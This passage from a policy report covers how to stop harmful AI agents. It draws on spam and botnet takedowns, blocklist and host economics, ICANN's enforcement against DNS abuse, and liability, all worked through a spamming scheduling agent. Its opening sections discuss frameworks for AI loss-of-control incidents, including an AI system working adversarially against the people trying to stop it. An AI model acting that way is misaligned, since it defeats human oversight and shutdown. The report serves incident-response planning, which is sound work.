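Researchers have begun to plan for much worse cases, in which nobody can effectively restrain an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the policy research institute RAND Corporation, found that governments and developers had no common framework for recognising such an event. Developers' safety policies also set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

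Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition and detection criteria, and consider making developers report risks and incidents. Developers should plan how to escalate incidents and test those plans in regular exercises. Staff would get protected channels for reporting problems. Such channels might have helped at OpenAI, where one team had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

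*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes in more detail what responders could shut down. Its framework covers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so the scheduling agent falls far below its threshold. The framework sorts responses into three classes by how disruptive they are.

| Class | What responders could shut down | Who would decide |
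|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individual systems, up to one data centre | The developer or the facility, or an automatic switch |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud regions and parts of the network | Regulators and national governments |
| 2 | Power, industry and other critical infrastructure | The highest political level |

The framework also separates accidents from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, such as many agents reacting to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers. These are automatic switches that people set up in advance and can easily reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse. Against an adversarial system, responders would take increasingly drastic steps, each approved by a higher authority than the last. They would keep each measure in place until they verified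 that the threat was gone.

Class 2 measures could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve them for the most extreme danger, and considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for them because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

The framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident or verify what kind it was, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges as a major limitation. A stock exchange can halt trading automatically because it can monitor a price index. Agents have no equivalent measure, and officials would have to judge whether a failure was accidental before choosing which procedures to follow. The framework also includes little about how governments would coordinate, although a serious incident would probably cross borders. The Conficker group had to contact more than 100 countries just to block domain names.

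### Who may order a shutdown

In ordinary cases, contracts provide the quickest authority for a shutdown. They let vendors, hosting providers and platforms cut off their own customers, but none of these companies can order another to act.

A victim or a company could ask a court to order a vendor to suspend a customer, much as Microsoft went to court over No-IP's domains, and prosecutors can seek warrants. But a court's order may have no force in the country where the server is. In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power applies to whole models, so it would be little use for quickly stopping one firm's agent.

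The evidence needed for a shutdown should depend on how much harm the shutdown would do. Gruetzemacher suggests that responders use a class of measures only when the harm from the incident is about as large as the harm the measures would do. The same idea works for smaller decisions. Suppose *p* is the probability that the vendor has found the right account, and *H* is the harm that stopping it would prevent. Let *W* be the loss to an innocent customer if the vendor is wrong, and *B* the loss to bystanders whether or not the vendor is right. A shutdown does more good than harm if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W* + *B*.

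Suppose that suspending the right account prevents $2,000 of harm, suspending the wrong one costs a small firm $500, and neither affects bystanders. The vendor should then suspend an account once it is more than 20% sure that the account is the right one. If the vendor would have to withdraw the model instead, at a cost of $1 million to other customers, even certainty would not justify doing so. A vendor can therefore pause an account on fairly weak evidence, as long as it can restore the account quickly, but it should need much stronger evidence to close the account permanently.

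It is less clear who would be held responsible for a mistake. US courts normally require a company that asks for an urgent order to post a bond, which can compensate a party the order wrongly restrains. But No-IP's millions of customers were not parties to the case. A vendor's contract usually limits what the vendor owes a customer it wrongly suspends, and bystanders may have no contract with anyone involved.

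Vendors, like blocklist maintainers, should be liable for ignoring their own evidence or an appeal, but not for every honest mistake. Someone who knowingly files a false report should pay for the damage it causes. When a shutdown would affect thousands of bystanders, whoever requests it should also have to show beforehand that it will stay as narrow as promised, and a named official should be responsible for ending it.

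### The weekend's takedown

In version one, the vendor can stop the scheduling agent without any coordinated operation. A circuit-breaker that stopped the agent at a message limit would be better still. Suppose the vendor let customers set the limit and the firm had chosen its usual 200 messages a day. At eleven messages a minute, the agent would reach the limit within 20 minutes of the counter failing. Even if the limit reset every midnight, the agent could send no more than 800 messages by Monday morning. The firm's other agents could keep working.

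Version two requires a small takedown. The hosting provider has to disconnect the server, the registrar has to suspend the mail domain, and the forum and the code host have to close the agent's accounts. If they act on different days, the operator can replace each part while the others keep working. The hosting provider should also keep a copy of the server's disk, which may help investigators find the operator.

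Suppose they all act at noon on Saturday, when the agent has sent about 11,600 messages. If the operator needs a day to return, as the typical booter does, the agent would start again at noon on Sunday and send another 12,900 by Monday morning. The takedown would prevent about 15,500 of the 40,000 messages.

Police are unlikely to organise even this much over a weekend for a spam case. Endgame targets gangs that cause millions of dollars in losses, and Eurojust has supported the authorities behind it since 2022. The companies would have to cooperate voluntarily, probably at a CERT's request, and a hosting provider that wanted a court order first could delay the whole plan until Monday.

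## Why some intermediaries act on abuse and others do not

A hosting provider loses almost nothing by leaving the scheduling agent running until Monday. The agent's operator pays the provider, while the people who receive the messages are other companies' customers. Economists call harm that a business causes to outsiders an externality. Externalities explain much of the mixed record of abuse desks, registrars and takedowns, because the company that could stop the harm often bears little of it.

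### What a complaint costs a host

Suppose a host rents out a server for $95 a month, of which $30 is profit. The customer uses it to send 40,000 unwanted messages, and each takes its recipient five seconds to deal with. That adds up to about 56 hours, or $2,000 if people's time is worth $36 an hour. Investigating a complaint costs the host $20 in staff time. If the host disconnects the customer, it also loses $90 in profit from the three months the customer would have stayed.

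| | Host ignores the complaint | Host disconnects the customer at once |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $0 | −$20 |
| Profit from the customer | +$90 | $0 |
| Result for the host | +$90 | −$20 |
| Harm to recipients | $2,000 | Close to $0 |

The host would have to give up $110 to save strangers $2,000. A blocklist can change the host's decision. Let *L* be the host's loss from being listed, *q* the chance that ignoring the complaint leads to a listing, *h* the cost of handling the complaint and *m* the lost profit. The host does better by acting if *qL* is greater than *h* + *m*, which is $110 here. If a listing of its whole address range would cost $1,200 in departing customers and support calls, a chance of just over 9% is enough. If the listing covers only the spammer's address and costs the host $10, the host does better by ignoring the complaint even when a listing is certain. This is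 the reason for widening a listing to include a host's innocent customers.

Invalid complaints weaken the incentive further. If only one complaint in ten is valid, the host spends $200 on staff time for each real spammer it finds, and the chance of a listing has to exceed 24% for acting to be worthwhile.

Some networks may profit from abuse. In the August 2026 thread with Ramasubramanian, Massar pointed out that abusive traffic can bring a network's incoming and outgoing flows closer to balance, which may lower what it pays to connect to other networks.

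### Similar companies, different results

Companies in the same market behave differently, so outside incentives don't explain everything. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) found such differences among internet access providers, using data from a spam trap that 138 million IP addresses had contacted between 2005 and 2008. Most spam at the time came from infected computers, so the paper used these addresses to estimate how many infected machines each provider had on its network.

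Ten providers accounted for around 30% of the addresses worldwide, and 50 accounted for over half. Providers with similar numbers of customers typically differed by a factor of a hundred in how many of these addresses they had, and often by more than a factor of ten even within one country. Addresses are an imperfect measure because providers reassign them, but the pattern also held for daily counts and spam volume.

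Large providers had slightly fewer spam sources per customer than small ones, possibly because they had automated more of the work. Many people in the industry had believed the biggest providers were the worst because they were too big to block. Providers that earned less per customer did no worse than others, so tight budgets don't seem to explain the differences between providers. Managers evidently had considerable freedom to do better under existing laws and prices.

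Few of them seem to have used it fully. Van Eeten and colleagues mention a provider with over four million customers that contacted roughly 1,000 of them a month about infections. If only 1% of its customers had an infected machine, that would be over 40,000.

### Quarantining the customer

An access provider can give an infected customer a strong reason to clean up by restricting their connection. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019) with a European provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, malware that attacks equipment such as cameras and video recorders. The provider put some of these customers in a "walled garden", where they could reach only 41 websites, including online banking and sources of clean-up tools. Their browsers showed a page explaining the problem. They could get out by filling in a form describing what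 they had done about it.

The researchers randomly assigned about 40 customers to each of three groups: quarantine, an email or no notice. After 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 77% of those who got an email and 74% of those who heard nothing. The email had no measurable effect. Many customers who heard nothing were clean, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai, so quarantine might achieve less against more persistent malware.

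Quarantine seems to work even when customers can leave it without removing the infection. Çetin, Altena and colleagues had earlier studied 1,736 quarantines at a provider that let customers release themselves easily the first two times. They found that 71% of customers removed the infection during their first quarantine, but the study had no comparison group.

But quarantine creates work for the provider and risks losing it customers. About half of the quarantined customers in the experiment called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who got only an email. Of 97 customers quarantined before the experiment, 18 complained that they couldn't work and five threatened to cancel their contracts. Quarantine mostly benefits strangers whom the infected devices would have attacked. Çetin and colleagues therefore doubted that many providers would adopt it voluntarily, and suggested that governments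 might have to make providers liable.

### The banks behind the spam

The researchers who traced the Grum message had suggested targeting the few banks that handled payments for spam-advertised goods. A seller can replace a suspended domain in minutes for a few dollars, but may need weeks to find another bank that will take its business. Banks commonly hold back a tenth of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and a seller that loses its account may lose this money too.

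A bank has little reason of its own to turn such a seller away, but the card networks can pressure it to, because it cannot process card payments without them. From about 2010, trademark owners made undercover purchases and reported them to Visa and Mastercard. The network then identified the seller's bank and told it to deal with the problem or face a fine.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years by buying from them repeatedly. The table shows what happened to the next purchase after a seller stopped using an account.

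| Next purchase | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks, but overall they did not make sellers much more likely to stop taking cards. They hurt sellers of pirated software more. Purchases from these sellers stopped for good after six of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with eight of the 44 that did not. One large software maker had gone after every new account these sellers opened. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software.

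Sellers also found ways around the pressure. Only a trademark's owner could complain about its use, so two software programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products. Drug sellers disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries, and the share of mislabelled transactions rose from just over 10% to nearly 70%. Another programme demanded photo ID from new customers to keep investigators out. This also drove away real customers, and one of its advertisers said only about 10% of orders now went through.

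Payment companies can also hurt lawful businesses by cutting off their payments. An unpopular but legal publisher depends on the same few card networks as a seller of counterfeit drugs. The book chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* warns that payment companies have wide discretion over what counts as inappropriate, and may use it against sites that have broken no law.

### Selling tolerance

Some hosts sell their willingness to ignore abuse. MaxiDed advertised which kinds of abuse it allowed on each server until Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed seven years of its seized records.

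MaxiDed ran a marketplace where outside merchants offered servers rented from 394 ordinary hosting companies. It had no network of its own that others could disconnect, as they had disconnected McColo. MaxiDed took 20% of each sale. Customers paid in advance, so they lost their money if the hosting company shut a server down early. This happened to no more than 23% of the servers in any category of abuse. Customers with the riskiest uses typically rented for a month at a time and lost about six days when a server was shut down.

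The median price of a dedicated server was $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it did not. In the worked example, an extra $51 a month would raise the cost of disconnecting the customer from $110 to $263, and the host would act only if the chance of a damaging listing exceeded 22%. But MaxiDed and its merchants collected this premium. The real hosts, which received many of the complaints, earned their normal rent. They had no special reason to protect the customers, yet most of the servers ran for their full term.

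MaxiDed did not make much money from tolerating abuse. Its revenue over the seven years was $3.4 million, of which about $280,000 was profit before salaries, though its owners also ran a far more profitable file-sharing site. Noroozian and colleagues concluded that even a small rise in costs might make such a business unsustainable. Payment had been another weak point, but by 2018 MaxiDed was moving to cryptocurrency.

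### A duty written into contracts

A contract can make ignoring abuse expensive for every company in a market. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries to act promptly when they have good evidence that someone is using a domain for DNS abuse. DNS abuse means phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake websites), and spam that delivers any of these. A registrar that loses its ICANN accreditation can no longer sell .com names, so the potential penalty is much larger than the profit from any one customer.

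In the first six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations and resolved 154 cases, which led to the suspension of over 2,700 domains. By 5 December 2025 it had opened 463 investigations in total, according to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) relays the full two-year count of nearly 530 investigations, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains. ICANN therefore opened about 32 investigations a month at first and fewer than 20 a month after that.

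The slowdown could mean registrars were complying or ICANN was doing less. CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* cautions that more complaints do not necessarily mean more abuse, nor more cases stronger enforcement. The 25,000 domains are few compared with the hundreds of thousands that some registries suspend every year, but they exclude abuse that registrars dealt with before ICANN intervened.

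In February 2026, ICANN closed 745 of the 912 complaints it received about registrars' handling of abuse before sending the registrar a first inquiry (ICANN, 2026). Some complainants may have lacked evidence or complained about matters outside the contract, but the totals do not show how many. Since outside complaints prompt most investigations, a registrar may escape attention if victims of abuse involving its domains don't know about ICANN. ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) is a plan to look for violations that complaints and audits miss.

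ICANN's strongest penalty for DNS abuse is ending a registrar's accreditation. It did this to Trustname on 27 August 2026, after trying for months to get the company to act on phishing reports (NetBeacon, *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement*, 2026). The threat of losing accreditation may persuade a registrar that wants to stay in business, but this case shows that a determined one can hold out for months.

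### Which agent companies resemble which

A model vendor is under less outside pressure to act on abuse than a large mail provider, although both serve millions of customers and can suspend an account that sends abuse. If a mail provider tolerates spammers, other providers will filter its mail and its honest users will complain. A platform can't put similar pressure on a model vendor, because it usually doesn't know which vendor's model is behind an agent. The vendor also earns revenue from the abuse. If each of the scheduling agent's messages takes a cent's worth of model calls, the vendor earns $400 from the weekend.

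Vendors do act against some abusers. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports about accounts they have banned. According to Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, the company banned accounts as it found them over about ten days. Vendors have good reason to investigate espionage because, unlike unwanted offers of scheduling software, it attracts the attention of governments and newspapers. The number of bans is also weak evidence of how many abusive accounts a vendor has missed.

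People who want to avoid a vendor's checks can buy access elsewhere. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. A reseller resembles one of MaxiDed's merchants, because the vendor sees the reseller's account but not the person using it. A company that runs open models for anyone who pays, and promises not to monitor them, is closer to MaxiDed itself. But such a company needs expensive chips, which it probably has to rent from a cloud company.

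| Agent company | Closest older case | What it risks by ignoring abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Large mail provider | Its reputation, if the case becomes public |
| Seller of unmonitored model access | MaxiDed | Losing its supplier |
| Cloud company that rents out chips | The hosts MaxiDed's merchants used | Little, while the customer pays |
| Payment company | The banks in the spam trade | Fines, if a card network's rules cover the sale |

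Cloud companies could put the same kind of pressure on sellers of model access that banks put on spammers. Only some cloud companies have enough advanced chips, and a seller could not replace its cloud provider as easily as a domain. The leading model vendors are about as concentrated as the banks were, since most widely used agents rely on a few families of models. But the banks acted because Visa and Mastercard could fine them, and no organisation has similar power over cloud companies or model vendors.

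### Pressure, contracts or liability

People who favour voluntary pressure can argue that if one access provider can have a tenth as many infections as a competitor under the same laws, the others could improve without new laws. Pressure can work within days, whereas legislation takes years. Organisations can also make it easier for companies to cooperate. CircleID's *Where Does the Trusted Notifier Fit?* describes a new network that uses rewards and indemnity to align the interests of victims, the people who report abuse and the companies that receive the reports. Indemnity matters because a host that wrongly disconnects a customer may face a claim.

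But voluntary pressure works only on companies that stand to lose something by ignoring it. MaxiDed's customers paid it to tolerate abuse, so a reputation for doing so attracted business. Vendors do care about their reputations, but few victims know which vendor to blame.

A contract duty also reaches companies that don't care what others think of them. It protects careful companies from losing business to careless ones, because all must follow the same rule. ICANN's approach is hard to apply to agents because somebody has to hold the contracts. Every registrar of .com names needs ICANN's accreditation, but no organisation accredits agent vendors. Cloud or payment companies could impose such a duty on their customers, but they would have the same power over lawful businesses that worries critics of the card networks. Even ICANN's narrower rules raise this concern. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters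 Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* reports that commenters on ICANN's plan to make registrars check domains linked to known abuse wanted safeguards, so that a weak connection to abuse would not bring down a legitimate site.

Liability deals with the externality most directly, by making the company pay for harm it could have prevented while letting it choose the method. Van Eeten and colleagues discuss a 2008 proposal that access providers pay fixed damages if they do not respond promptly to requests to remove infected machines. With fixed damages, victims would not have to prove their losses, which e360 failed to do even after winning its case against Spamhaus. The less often damages are collected, the higher they would have to be. If only one ignored complaint in 20 leads to a payment, the host in the worked example would give up $110 only if the damages exceeded $2,200.

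A vendor that faces a penalty as large as $2,200 for missing an abuser, and none for suspending an innocent firm, will suspend firms on very weak evidence, so it should be liable for careless suspensions too. Legal scholars have doubted whether liability rules would work, because victims may not be able to meet the burden of proof.

Liability could fall on operators instead. An operator chooses an agent's task and limits, and can prevent many failures with little effort. A vendor often can't tell wanted messages from unwanted ones. It seems fairer to hold operators responsible for what their agents do, and vendors only if they ignore a well-supported report. The main weakness is that an operator using a false name will not pay, and a self-hosted agent has no vendor to hold responsible.

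### Who pays for the weekend

In version one, each recipient of the scheduling agent's messages loses about five cents' worth of time, so nobody will sue the firm, but a regulator could fine it. At ten cents a message, the fine would be $4,000, and an alarm on the message counter would have cost the owner much less. If the vendor also had to respond within four hours to a well-supported report, and the forum sent one at 9 p.m. on Friday, the agent would have sent about 4,500 messages before it stopped.

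In version two, a fine would be addressed to an invented name. ICANN's contracts would not require the registrar to act, because unwanted advertising that carries no phishing or malware does not count as DNS abuse. If the law made the hosting provider pay for ignoring valid complaints, the provider would probably disconnect the server sooner, but the operator could move to a host that charges extra to tolerate abuse in a country without such a law. At MaxiDed's prices, that would cost an extra $51 a month, or about a tenth of a cent for each of the 40,000 messages.
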